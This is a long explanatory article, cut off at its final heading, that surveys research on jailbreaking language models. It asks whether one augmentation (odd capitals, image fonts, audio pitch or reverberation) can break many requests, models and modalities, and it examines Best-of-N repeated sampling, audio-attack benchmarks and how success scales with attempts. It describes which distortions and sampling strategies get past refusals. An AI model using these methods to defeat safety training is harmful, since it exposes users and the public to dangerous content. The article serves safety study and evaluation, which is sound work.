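# Is there a universal jailbreak augmentation? How attacks on AI models transfer within and between text, images and audio

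## What would count as a universal jailbreak augmentation?

Companies that release large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse some requests, like those for help with weapons or malware. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. Many jailbreaks work through wording. Business Standard's *Explained* describes role-play, in which the user asks the model to play a character with no restrictions. It also describes Crescendo, a technique from Microsoft's 2024 research that leads a model through harmless-looking questions towards a forbidden one.

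Other jailbreaks keep the wording of a request but change its form. For example, the request might be written with odd capitals, shown in an image in a strange font, or spoken at a raised pitch. Such a change is called an augmentation, a term from machine learning, where engineers enlarge a training set with flipped, cropped or noisy copies of its examples. A universal jailbreak augmentation would be a single change of this sort that works on many requests, many models and more than one modality, or type of input (text, image or audio).

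*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) requires augmentations to keep the request intelligible and its intent recognisable. This makes a successful attack puzzling, because the model evidently decodes the request well enough to answer it but doesn't refuse.

In an optimised perturbation, unlike an augmentation, the attacker computes the change to cause a chosen behaviour, either by search or with gradients (which measure how the model's output would shift if each part of the input changed slightly). The result often looks like static or gibberish. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) defines the jailbreak case as a search for the perturbation δ, with size ‖δ‖ of at most ε, that maximises the probability of harmful content in the output F(X + δ). Gradients require white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights.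 An augmentation needs only black-box access, which lets the attacker send inputs and read outputs.

Researchers score both kinds of attack by attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer. The rate depends partly on how they grade the answers. Hughes and colleagues used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. They had GPT-4o grade the answers, reviewed by hand every answer it flagged, and counted an answer as a success if it held relevant information, even if incomplete. A stricter rule would have given lower rates. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) used Claude 3 Opus to score how harmful and how helpful each answer was, so its percentages and the HarmBench ones measure different things. An ASR also means little without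 the number of attempts the attacker had at each request.

### Requests, models, modalities

The narrowest jailbreak works for one request, on one model, in one modality. People use "universal" for a jailbreak that works for more requests, on more models or in more modalities.

In the technical literature, "universal" usually means that an attack works across different requests. Schaeffer and colleagues define universality as success on all possible inputs, but they apply the term to images that each drew a diverse range of harmful answers from the attacked model. An attack is transferable if it works on models it was not made on. It shows cross-modal transfer if it still works after being converted from one modality to another, such as from text to speech. An attack can be universal without being transferable. The images that Schaeffer and colleagues optimised, for example, were universal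 on the attacked models but had little or no effect on nearly all others.

The question has a strong form and a weak one. The strong form is whether a single fixed change works on most requests and most models, whether the request is text, an image or audio. The weak form is whether a single general scheme works when the attacker adapts it to each modality. For example, the scheme "distort the surface of the request" might mean misspelling words in text, using odd lettering in an image and adding background noise to a recording.

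The weak form could be trivially true, since almost any set of attacks counts as one scheme if the description is loose enough. To be meaningful, it needs a scheme that an attacker can apply to a new modality without searching again for something that works there. The obvious candidate is Best-of-N (Hughes et al.), which samples many randomly augmented versions of a request until one succeeds and uses a separate set of augmentations for each modality.

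### A toy table

A small invented example clears up most of the confusion about universality across requests. It has five harmful requests, five augmentations, and a model that always responds to the same input in the same way.

| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 | Request 5 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation A | breaks | – | – | – | – | 20% |
| Augmentation B | – | breaks | – | – | – | 20% |
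| Augmentation C | – | – | breaks | – | – | 20% |
| Augmentation D | – | – | – | breaks | – | 20% |
| Augmentation E | – | – | – | – | breaks | 20% |
| All five, in turn | breaks | breaks | breaks | breaks | breaks | 100% |

An attacker who tries all five augmentations gets an answer to every request. But no single augmentation works on more than 20% of the requests, so none in the table counts as universal.

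Let s(a, r) be 1 if augmentation a breaks request r, and 0 if it doesn't. The best single augmentation scores the maximum over a of the average over r, here 0.2. An attacker who tries every augmentation on each request scores the average over r of the maximum over a, here 1. With k augmentations, the second score can be up to k times the first. So if an attack tries a thousand fixed augmentations and succeeds on 80% of requests, we can conclude only that the best one works on at least 0.08% of them. It may work on far more, but we can't work that out from the overall success rate.

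The individual scores also don't determine how often an attacker would succeed by trying all five augmentations on each request. If all five broke Request 1 and nothing else, each would score 20%, and so would all five together. If instead the model answers partly by chance, as real ones usually do, and every attempt on every request has an independent 20% chance of success, five attempts would break about 67% of requests (1 − 0.8⁵). Looking for a common flaw therefore requires the whole table of results, request by request, although an attacker who wants one particular answer needs only one augmentation that works on that request.

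### How text, images and audio enter a model

Whether the strong form even makes sense depends on what happens to an input before the language model processes it.

A tokeniser cuts text into tokens, which are common words and word fragments, and the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Scrambled letters or erratic capitals tend to split a familiar word into unfamiliar fragments. A person still reads the same request, but the model receives a different and often longer sequence of vectors.

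Models need additional components to process images. In the general scheme that Jain and colleagues set out, an encoder for each modality turns the raw input into vectors, called a representation; a fusion step combines the representations; and a decoder produces the output. Many vision-language models, which take images as well as text, join an existing image encoder to an existing language model through a projector, a small trained network that maps the encoder's output into the language model's input space. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, builders commonly train the projector on its own first, then train it together with the language model, although some skip the first stage. In such a system, changing the font of text in an image alters the pixels, and therefore the encoder's output, but leaves the text tokens unchanged. Jain and colleagues point out that builders often use encoders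 pretrained on one modality, and that these inherit the adversarial weaknesses of the models they come from.

The effect of an audio attack depends first on whether the language model receives any sound. Some voice products run a separate speech recogniser and pass only its transcript to the language model. Pitch, speed and background music can then matter only by changing the transcript, so an audio jailbreak on such a product is a text jailbreak with transcription errors. An audio-language model instead takes in the output of an audio encoder, so tone and noise can affect it directly. Hughes and colleagues tested audio systems including DiVA, an open model built from Llama 3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime API, which accepts and returns speech.

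Some designs merge the streams sooner. In early fusion, developers turn image patches or short stretches of sound into units in the same sequence as text tokens, and train one network on the mixture from the start. An omni-model is a language model trained on several modalities together. In the fullest version, training is end to end, so every part is adjusted using errors in the final output. The categories overlap, since an omni-model may still contain encoders, and outsiders attacking a closed commercial system often don't know which design it uses.

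The strong form is hard to satisfy because no change to the raw data applies to every modality. Text has no pitch to shift, audio has no letters to capitalize, and a grid of pixel values can't be added to a sentence. A candidate would have to act on something the modalities share. One option is the wording, but a jailbreak that rewrites the wording is no longer an augmentation. The other is the model's internal representations of text, images and sound, which may come to resemble one another.

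A few changes can be partly carried over from one modality to another. For example, an attacker can type a misspelled word or draw it in an image. Hughes and colleagues could have compared the two, but they chose not to apply the scrambling and capitals from their text experiments to the text in their images. Their results across modalities therefore bear on the weak form but do not test the strong form.

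### The precedent in image classifiers

Within one modality, something close to the strong claim has been true for years. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, studied image classifiers, networks that assign a photograph one label from a fixed list. They looked for a single faint pattern which, added to almost any photograph, changes the label. Formally, they sought a vector v that satisfies two conditions:

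- ‖v‖ ≤ ξ, so that the pattern stays nearly invisible;
- P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ, where k(x) is the label that the classifier gives to image x, and the probability runs over natural images.

The vector comes first here and the images vary, which is what the toy table lacks: a single row that breaks nearly every column.

They found such vectors for all six networks they tried. They computed each vector from 10,000 training images and tested it on 50,000 others. Under the cap on the largest change to any one pixel value, the vectors changed the labels of 77.8% of test images on VGG-19 and 93.7% on VGG-F, with the other networks in between. The vectors also worked on networks that weren't used to compute them, changing between 39.2% and 74.0% of labels. The paper therefore calls them doubly universal, across images and across networks. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses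 in computer vision* (2021) separates the two properties and uses "universal" to mean only that a vector works across images.

Three details about the pattern matter for jailbreaks. A pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 labels, changed the label GoogLeNet gave to more than 30% of unseen images. The same network also had several successful patterns that were nearly uncorrelated with one another. Training VGG-F further on perturbed images helped only somewhat, since a newly computed pattern still worked on 76.2% of the test set.

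Most of the perturbed images fell into a handful of "dominant" labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, which would explain why adding one pattern can move many different photographs into the same region. The analogue for language models would be a large region where the model complies, which one added pattern could reach from almost any request.

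The analogy is loose, though. An attack on a classifier succeeded if it produced any wrong label, while a jailbreak has to produce a coherent and harmful answer to the question asked. The patterns were also optimised with full access to a network, and no simple augmentation in the paper had the same effect. The paper tested only attacks on images.

### What evaluators mean by a universal jailbreak

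Universal jailbreaks already exist for every leading model, in the sense that safety evaluators give the term. The main source for this is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) defines universal jailbreaks as attacks that work across a range of malicious requests for a given model, and states that the institute had found them for every system it had tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

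Such a jailbreak is a reusable prompting strategy. It may be long and elaborate, it need not preserve the form of an ordinary request, and it has to work on only one model. "A universal jailbreak for every system" means that each system has at least one, which doesn't imply that any single jailbreak works on all systems. The toy table shows the same distinction for requests.

The time needed to find these jailbreaks also varies widely. In two tests of biological-misuse safeguards on systems released six months apart, the institute's experts needed 10 minutes for the earlier system, using a publicly known weakness, and over 7 hours for the later one, which required a new attack. Even on one model, a jailbreak can work for only a narrow range of requests. The summary of *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, gives jailbreak times of 5 hours for biological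 misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

The institute's latest published finding of this kind, from spring 2026, concerns OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, found a universal jailbreak that got the model to produce prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including when the model acted as an agent over many turns. The jailbreak took six hours to develop, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

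FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, counts an attack as universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as biological or cyber threats. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which the nonprofit ran 1,500 combinations of publicly documented techniques against each of four models. It found 448 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The search was systematic but basic, so an expert with a few days might still find a universal jailbreak on either of the last two models.

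Refusal rates also don't show whether a jailbreak is universal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59% of requests in OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, and that its successor, Astra, refuses 91.5%. The 8.5% that Astra doesn't refuse could come from one jailbreak that works nearly every time or from many that each work occasionally, and only the first would be universal in the evaluators' sense.

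## Does any single augmentation work on most requests?

The universal jailbreaks that evaluators find are prompting strategies, often elaborate ones. The fullest attempt to find out whether a simple change of form can also be a universal jailbreak is in an appendix to *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Hughes and colleagues searched in several ways for a single audio augmentation that would work on most requests, and they didn't find one. They had tried at least one of these searches before they developed Best-of-N, which draws a new augmentation for every attempt.

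Audio is a sensible place to look for a single augmentation that works on most requests, because pitch, speed and loudness can each take any value in a range, whereas a text of a given length has a finite number of variants. Most of the tests gave spoken versions of the 159 HarmBench requests to Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two Google models from 2024 that accept recorded speech.

### One change at a time

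The researchers started with a synthetic voice reading each request in a standard American accent, then changed one thing about the recording. They varied its speed, pitch or volume, added reverberation, or put speech, noise or music in the background. They also used voices with other accents and emotional tones.

Across both Gemini models, DiVA and GPT-4o, the best single change raised the ASR by only about 5 percentage points over the unaltered voice. Because of rate limits, Hughes and colleagues tested GPT-4o on only 74 of the 159 requests. Neither raising nor lowering the pitch had a consistent effect, reverberation made little difference, and very fast speech pushed the ASR close to zero, probably because the models could no longer make out the words. Hughes and colleagues suggest that developers already train audio models on distortions like these, which would make the models robust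 to them.

This test would have detected a universal augmentation made of one simple distortion, but not one that needs two or more distortions combined, such as slow speech over music.

### Random combinations

So they drew 480 random combinations of the augmentation types that Best-of-N uses for audio and applied each one to all 159 requests, this time spoken in human voices. No combination worked on more than five requests (under 4%) on either Gemini model.

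This table is the toy table from the previous section, filled in with real data. Any one cell is unreliable because the models answer partly by chance, but each row pools 159 cells. An augmentation that really worked half the time would have worked on about 80 requests, and chance can't plausibly explain a result as low as five.

The test can't rule out a rare universal augmentation. If one in a hundred possible combinations were universal, 480 random draws would miss them all less than 1% of the time, but if only one in a thousand were, that chance would rise to about 62%. Finding something that rare requires a search that uses earlier results to choose which combinations to try next.

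### Searches that learn from their results

Hughes and colleagues first combined the most promising settings from the single-change tests in groups of two to six, which they call manual stacking. To get more successes to learn from, they added requests that two automated methods, PAIR and TAP, had already reworded into jailbreaks. In both methods, one language model keeps rewriting a request until another answers it. They used 175 requests to choose the combinations and another 175 to test them.

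Some combinations raised the ASR on the requests that the researchers used to choose them, but the improvement over unaltered audio was insignificant on the test requests. Across all requests, the best stacked combination reached an ASR of 5% on Flash and 8% on Pro, which is higher than the random combinations achieved but far below half.

They also built a greedy search. In each round they tried a batch of candidate changes on 60 requests, kept the one that raised the ASR most, and built the next round on it. The ASR on those 60 requests rose for about a dozen rounds and then levelled off. On other requests it didn't rise, and in most versions of the experiment it ended below the ASR for unaltered recordings.

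If an augmentation's gain on the training requests vanishes on new ones, the search has overfit to chance features of its sample. Suppose, for example, that 50 augmentations are all equally useless, and each request has a 10% chance of getting an answer whichever one the attacker uses. On 60 requests, each augmentation will break about six on average, but the luckiest of the 50 will typically break about 12. A researcher who picked that one would report that it had doubled the ASR to 20%. On new requests the ASR would fall back to 10%, because the augmentation was no better than the others. A greedy search repeats this selection every round, so it has many chances to pick augmentations that were only lucky.

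An augmentation could succeed by luck, or it could have a real effect on a few particular requests, which the search then exploits, and do nothing for others. In either case, it isn't universal. Hughes and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and conclude that effective augmentations depend largely on the prompt.

Their most automated attempt used CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm. It draws a population of augmentations from a bell-shaped distribution, scores each by its ASR on a batch of requests, shifts the distribution towards the high scorers, and repeats. The researchers ran it on borderline requests, which the model answered 40% to 60% of the time under repeated sampling. If some direction in the space of augmentations led towards compliance, the effect should have appeared first on these requests. The ASR fluctuated from step to step, with no upward trend on any of the three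 sets they tried.

They also tested Morse code, which completely changes the form of a request while preserving every letter. The Gemini 1.5 models detected the beeps but couldn't reliably distinguish long ones from short ones. An augmentation has to be unusual enough to get past a refusal, but the model must still be able to decode it.

### Why the searches had little to work with

A search that improves step by step relies on slight variations of a good solution also being good. Hughes and colleagues tested this by making small changes to augmented recordings that had already jailbroken Gemini 1.5 Flash. Replaying the same file succeeded about 15% of the time. Speeding up the original recording by 10% before applying the same augmentation cut the success rate by a factor of ten. Adding a spoken "please" at the start and "thanks" at the end, which doesn't change the meaning, cut it from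 about 15% to 2.5%.

Even reapplying the same augmentation to the same recording lowered the success rate from 14.6% to 9.7%. The audio software introduces tiny variations each time, so although the new file sounded identical to the old one, more than half of its waveform values differed slightly.

This brittleness is evidence against a universal augmentation. Requests read by different people differ by much more than a 10% change in speed. If an augmentation mostly stops working when the same sentence is played slightly faster, there's little reason to expect it to work on another sentence. Brittleness also helps explain the flat line from the evolutionary search, since a small change to a successful augmentation usually makes it fail.

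Successful augmentations may share something that a search over ASR misses. To test this, the researchers assembled 1,804 augmented recordings, half of them successful jailbreaks and half not, and trained standard statistical classifiers to tell the two groups apart. The classifiers received the augmentation values and a numerical encoding of the original recording. They were scored by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.65 with both inputs and 0.68 with the augmentation values alone.

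Hughes and colleagues reasonably read this as limited predictive value, but no classifier could have come close to 1, because the same file often gives different results on a second try. They had also balanced successes and failures within each request, so knowing which request a recording came from could barely help. It therefore isn't surprising that the score rose slightly when they left that information out.

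An AUC of 0.68 is still better than guessing. It suggests that some regions of the space of augmentations are slightly more dangerous than others, which fits the researchers' observation that effective augmentations tend to cluster. They suspect that models are weaker on audio that is less like what they were trained on. They found no link between the topic of a request and the augmentations that worked on it. Some augmentations may therefore be slightly more effective in general, but this tendency is far too weak to make any one of them work on most requests.

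### How much the negative result rules out

The 480-combination test is strong evidence, because a common universal augmentation would have stood out in it. The guided searches are weaker evidence because their only signal was whether each answer was harmful, so a near miss looked the same as a flat refusal. Hughes and colleagues note that log probabilities, which record how likely a model was to produce each possible next word, might have guided the evolutionary search better. They call that search's results "preliminary" and claim only that their current implementation doesn't work.

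The searches also covered one modality, about eight kinds of distortion, and models that their makers have since replaced several times over.

Unlike these searches, attacks with more freedom to alter the audio and a better signal to guide them have found sounds that work on most requests. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) optimised sound against Qwen-Audio, an open model. Sound fitted to a single request almost never worked on others, but sound fitted to several worked on at least 73% of new ones. So a fixed piece of audio can be universal across requests to one model, and the failure that Hughes and colleagues report is specific to simple distortions.

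### Later tests in audio

In *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, the closest thing to a replication, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) applied 20 fixed edits, one at a time, to thousands of spoken requests and played the results to nine models. They judged the answers with Llama Guard 3, a Meta classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe, and counted only unsafe answers of more than 50 words as successes. The table shows how two of the edits changed the ASR on the more explicit requests, in percentage points.

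| Model | ASR, unedited | Machine noise added | Faster speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN-13B | 31.3% | +28.6 | −22.9 |
| SALMONN-7B | 31.4% | +20.3 | +14.3 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 18.2% | −1.1 | −2.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 16.8% | −6.1 | +1.1 |
| SpeechGPT | 14.1% | −5.5 | +0.2 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.7% | 0 | +1.5 |

Adding machine noise worked on most requests for SALMONN-13B, an open research model, which answered about 60% of them. But the model already answered nearly a third without any edit, and with the same noise it answered only 22% of a second set of less explicit requests. The noise made Qwen2-Audio and SpeechGPT slightly safer. Faster speech had opposite effects on two sizes of SALMONN. Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4o-Audio on a smaller sample and found that no edit added more than 1.7 points, consistent with the earlier result of about 5 points at most.

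They also tried 32 combinations of edits on each of 262 requests and counted a request as broken if any combination worked. This raised the ASR from 31.6% to 85.1% on SALMONN-7B and from 0.7% to 8.4% on GPT-4o-Audio. These figures correspond to the bottom row of the toy table. The 85.1% alone would be possible even if the best single combination worked on under 3% of requests. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) says that simple edits to speed, pitch, emotion or accent can significantly increase attack success, which is true for some models but not others.

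The strongest evidence against the negative result comes from Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025), in *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*. They converted 520 harmful instructions to speech in six languages and added fixed distortions. They deliberately chose five open models that refuse most harmful requests. Without distortion, the models gave unsafe answers 6% of the time on average. One reverberation effect raised this to 34%, and with it Qwen2-Audio gave unsafe answers to more than half the requests in four of the six languages. In a separate set of accented English recordings, a different reverberation effect led MERaLiON to give unsafe answers to more than half the requests in all six natural accents.

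This conflicts with Hughes and colleagues' finding that reverberation does very little. Both groups tested the model DiVA, and Roh and colleagues saw its unsafe answers to English requests rise from 1% to between 15% and 33%, depending on the reverberation. The groups used different requests, voices and reverberation effects, any of which could contribute to the conflicting results.

Another possible explanation is that the models often misheard the request and so failed to recognise it as harmful. A speech recogniser got 16% of the English words wrong under the mildest of the three reverberations and 48% under the harshest. An echo and a whisper effect, which left about nine words in ten intact, changed the English results by less than a point on every model. This explanation fits the German results less well, because the mildest reverberation produced more unsafe answers on average than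 a harsher one.

The grading adds to the problem. Llama Guard 3 labels answers as safe or unsafe, but an unsafe answer may not give the attacker what the request asked for. Roh and colleagues checked its labels by hand only for recordings with an echo, where the speech was still clear, so its error rate on responses to garbled words is unknown. Until someone grades the same answers with the stricter HarmBench method, the result is best read as a serious challenge of uncertain size on a few open models.

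The boldest claim about newer systems comes from *Acoustic Interference* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a "universal" audio attack on ten models. The attack pairs written jailbreak prompts with recordings of harmless sentences spoken in unusual synthetic styles. On Gemini 3 Pro, the ASR on one set of prompts rose from 34% with text alone to 93% with the recordings. Under a stricter rule that throws out any answer containing a stock refusal phrase, it rose from 16% to 45%.

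However, the attack tries recordings from a ranked list until one succeeds, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts. Much of its success also comes from the prompts, which were mostly existing jailbreaks. When Wang and colleagues switched to weaker prompts, only 1.1% of them worked on GPT-4o-Audio. The special styles may not matter much either, since ordinary synthetic speech had a 71% success rate on GPT-4o-Audio with the stronger prompts, compared with 76% for the best styles.

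Other audio benchmarks test something different. *Audio Jailbreak* (2025), for instance, uses an optimiser to tune seven kinds of distortion, so it measures how well an attack works when the attacker can adjust the audio, rather than how well one fixed change works.

### Text and images

No one seems to have published an equivalent of the 480-combination test for text or images on models from 2025 or 2026, although one could easily go unnoticed in an appendix, as the original did. For text, Hughes and colleagues only asked models to describe lists of successful and unsuccessful augmented prompts, and the descriptions showed no significant difference between the two.

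Most other work on text augmentations lets the attacker try many per request. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024), random changes to characters raised the average success rate by at least 10% on nearly all the models tested, but the attacker had 25 tries at each request. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) studies Best-of-N again, on open models of intermediate size, and samples several answers to each augmented prompt to explain how success grows with the number of attempts. We can't tell from either result how many requests the best single augmentation would break.

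## Why does repeated random variation succeed in text, images and audio?

Best-of-N does not need a universal augmentation. The attacker keeps sending randomly augmented versions of a request until another model grades an answer as harmful or the attacker reaches the limit of N attempts. No attempt uses the results of earlier ones. The procedure is the same for text, images and audio, and only the augmentations differ.

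In 2024, repeated random variation got harmful answers from every leading model that Hughes and colleagues tried. The table gives the share of their 159 requests that the attack got each model to answer within 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The audio figure for GPT-4o comes from the Realtime API.

| Model | Text | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% |
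| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | no audio input |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

When each request was made only once, in plain text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none. GPT-4o and both of these models were hardest to jailbreak through images. Audio was harder than text on GPT-4o but easier on Gemini 1.5 Pro. These figures are now out of date, but the reasons for them still matter.

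Repeated random variation succeeds largely because each attempt gives the attacker another chance. If each attempt at a request has an independent 1% chance of success, the attacker has a 63% chance of getting an answer within 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A developer who tested the same request once would almost certainly record a refusal. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) reports that, in practice, tests that sample one answer per prompt understate how vulnerable a model is.

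### Where the 1% comes from

The result of an attack can vary randomly for two reasons. First, a language model picks each next word partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely word, and at temperature 1 it samples from its full range of predictions. Second, the attacker's augmentations randomly change the input. Hughes and colleagues removed each source of randomness in turn.

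Best-of-N Jailbreaking first tested plain repetition, sending each request 500 times without augmentations. At temperature 0, this barely raised the attack success rate (ASR) in text, except on Gemini 1.5 Pro. At temperature 1, the ASR rose, but much more slowly than with augmentations. After 500 attempts, Best-of-N's ASR in text was between 3.5 and 22 times that of plain repetition on three leading models. In audio, it was 3 times as high on GPT-4o and 4.75 times as high on Gemini 1.5 Pro. With images, plain repetition never got a harmful answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

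The researchers then kept the augmentations but set the temperature to 0. The attack's success rate fell surprisingly little. In text, the drop ranged from 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus to 27.7 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The success rate fell more in audio, and they tentatively attributed this to the sound being filtered before it reaches the model.

So on those models, varying the input mattered more than varying the output. The gap is narrower on small open models. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. Plain repetition succeeded on 52 requests, random rewordings on 69, and the original Best-of-N augmentations on 89. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, an older model that had refused all of them at first. After 100 repetitions,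 the model had given at least one harmful answer to half of them, according to the researchers' stricter automated judge. A cruder check, which only looked for refusal phrases, put the figure at 100%.

### What a successful input is worth

Hughes and colleagues sent each successful input 100 more times. On average, these inputs worked again on 30% of tries for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. The researchers conclude that Best-of-N exploits randomness in the system rather than discovering reliable harmful patterns.

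That seems right, but 30% is also a high number, which suggests that some augmented versions of a request work much better than others. Imagine two models that each answer a certain request on 1% of attempts. On the first model, every augmented version has the same 1% chance. On the second, one version in 30 has a 30% chance and the rest have none. An attacker who draws a new version each time can't tell the two models apart, since each has a 63% chance of answering at least once in 100 attempts. But if the attacker resends a version that worked, it works again 1% of the time on the first model and 30% of the time on the second.

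The real models look more like the second case, since each request apparently has a few versions that are far more likely to succeed than the others. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first 100 text attempts failed for 59% of requests, so a typical attempt on those requests had roughly a 1% chance or less of working. Yet the versions that eventually succeeded on that model worked again 46% of the time. This pattern would also explain why plain repetition does badly, since it keeps trying a single version that is usually unlikely to work. It would also explain why the attack still works at temperature 0, where Hughes and colleagues found that a successful input tends to work either nearly always or nearly never.

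*Escaping Alignment* supports this picture with measurements inside open models. For each noisy version of a request, the paper compares how often the model gave an unsafe answer with the model's internal representation of the input just before it began answering. A linear readout of that representation accounted for 69% of the variation in this rate between versions of the same request. Most of the paper's experiments add noise to the vectors that represent words, which requires white-box access, but a check with character noise like that of Best-of-N showed the same pattern.

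The unreliability matters less to an attacker who wants a single answer, because one success is enough. *The Great Pretender* (2026), by contrast, counts a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds, so the ASR falls as attempts are added. An input that works 30% of the time would succeed five times in a row about once in 400 trials. According to *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), many early attacks searched for a prompt that reliably broke a model, while many recent evaluations try more candidates that each succeed less often.

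A universal augmentation would have to meet a standard closer to the strict one. Best-of-N's successful inputs don't meet that standard even for the request each was found on.

### Why success grows along a regular curve

Across models and modalities, Hughes and colleagues found that success follows roughly the same formula as attempts increase:

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

Here a sets the overall level and b sets the speed of improvement. Each tenfold increase in attempts divides −log(ASR) by 10^b, so the ASR slowly approaches 100%. Text attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an ASR of 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000, which implies a b of about 0.28. The formula then gives 75% at 6,000 attempts, close to the measured 74%. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the final ASR with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. Many models had a similar b, but their overall levels varied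 widely.

A curve of this kind, in which one quantity changes as a fixed power of another, is called a power law. A power law is surprising here because, if each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the probability that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than any power law.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) resolved the puzzle. Several of the Best-of-N researchers also worked on it. The failure rate for each request does fall exponentially with more attempts, but the chance that a single attempt succeeds varies widely between requests, and the published curve is an average over all of them. Three invented requests show the effect.

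| Attempts | 10% chance per attempt | 1% chance | 0.1% chance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |

The average success rate rises slowly because the harder requests are still unlikely to succeed by the time the easy one is certain to. In the Best-of-N data, the number of attempts each request needs is spread about evenly on a logarithmic scale, much as in this example.

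Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b only if the density of requests with success chance p is proportional to p^(b−1) when p is close to zero. When b is below 1, the density rises as p approaches zero, where the hardest requests are. They also explain why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with an ASR that rose faster than any power law. The attack broke every request on that model within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no tail of very hard requests.

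The shared formula is not a sign that text, images and audio share a weakness, because any process that retries tasks of very unequal difficulty can produce the same curve. Schaeffer and colleagues describe it in language models that make repeated attempts at mathematics problems, where there is no attack. The curve depends on the test set as well as the model, so a different collection of harmful requests could give different values of a and b.

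Forecasts based on this idea can be quite accurate. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the ASR at 1,000 attempts, with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, random augmentation did worse than another attack, ADV-LLM, on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

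*Escaping Alignment* disputes that there is a fixed power law. On small open models, the exponent kept rising with the number of attempts, and a power law fitted to the first 100 attempts poorly predicted the results at 10,000. The paper attributes earlier reports that the curve eventually turns exponential to the finite size of the test set. At some point only the hardest request is left, and from then on the average follows that one request.

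The dispute is relevant to the claim by Hughes and colleagues that Best-of-N "may eventually jailbreak any target request". Their formula always predicts this, because it approaches 100% for any values of a and b. If some requests had no chance of succeeding, the real curve would level off below 100%, but no feasible test could distinguish a chance of zero from one in a billion.

### Some requests are hard everywhere

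The number of attempts each request needs also measures its difficulty. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by difficulty on each model and compared the rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. For text, the correlation was between 0.6 and 0.8 for most pairs of models. Repeat runs on a single model, GPT-4o-mini, had correlations of 0.78 and 0.86, so rankings from two different models agreed almost as well as rankings from repeat runs on the same model.

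The number of attempts varied more between models than the rankings did, often by several orders of magnitude for the same request. A version of Llama 3 8B trained with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing when it moves towards harmful output, had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.5 with the other models. The type of defence therefore seems to affect which requests are hardest to jailbreak.

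The correlations between modalities were moderate. A request that took many attempts as text also tended to take many as an image or a recording, but with more exceptions.

This is the closest thing in the Best-of-N results to a property shared by all three modalities, and it is a property of the requests. A request keeps its meaning when converted from text to speech, and developers broadly agree on which requests are most harmful. Some requests are also easier to satisfy with a vague answer that a grader will accept. Either explanation would produce a correlation between modalities even if no augmentation worked in more than one of them.

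### A universal scheme, or a substitute for one?

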